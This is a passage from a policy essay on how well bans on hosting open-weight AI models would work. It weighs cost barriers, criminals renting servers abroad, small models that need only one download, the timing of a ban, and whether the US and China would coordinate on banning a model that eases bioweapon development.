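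That is a real obstacle for a teenager or a curious amateur, who could previously have opened an account with a host and paid a few dollars, but a ransomware gang can easily afford it. The gang could rent servers in a country without the ban, or from an American cloud company without saying which model it meant to run. A law could require cloud companies to ask large customers what they are running, but the gang would lie, and inspections thorough enough to detect the lie would also expose the hospital's files.

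So the reply holds for large models and for users with little money or skill, but it fails for a model that runs on a laptop, because the user needs a host only once, to download the file. A ban on a large model is also more effective if it starts before the weights appear, because it can then keep the model off the main platforms from the first day. If it starts a month later, other people are already passing on copies.

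A ban in one country would also push the files onto platforms elsewhere. Hugging Face is American and ModelScope is Chinese, so a hosting ban would have little effect unless both governments agreed to ban the same model. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They are most likely to agree to ban a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, because neither government could expect an epidemic to stay in the other's country.
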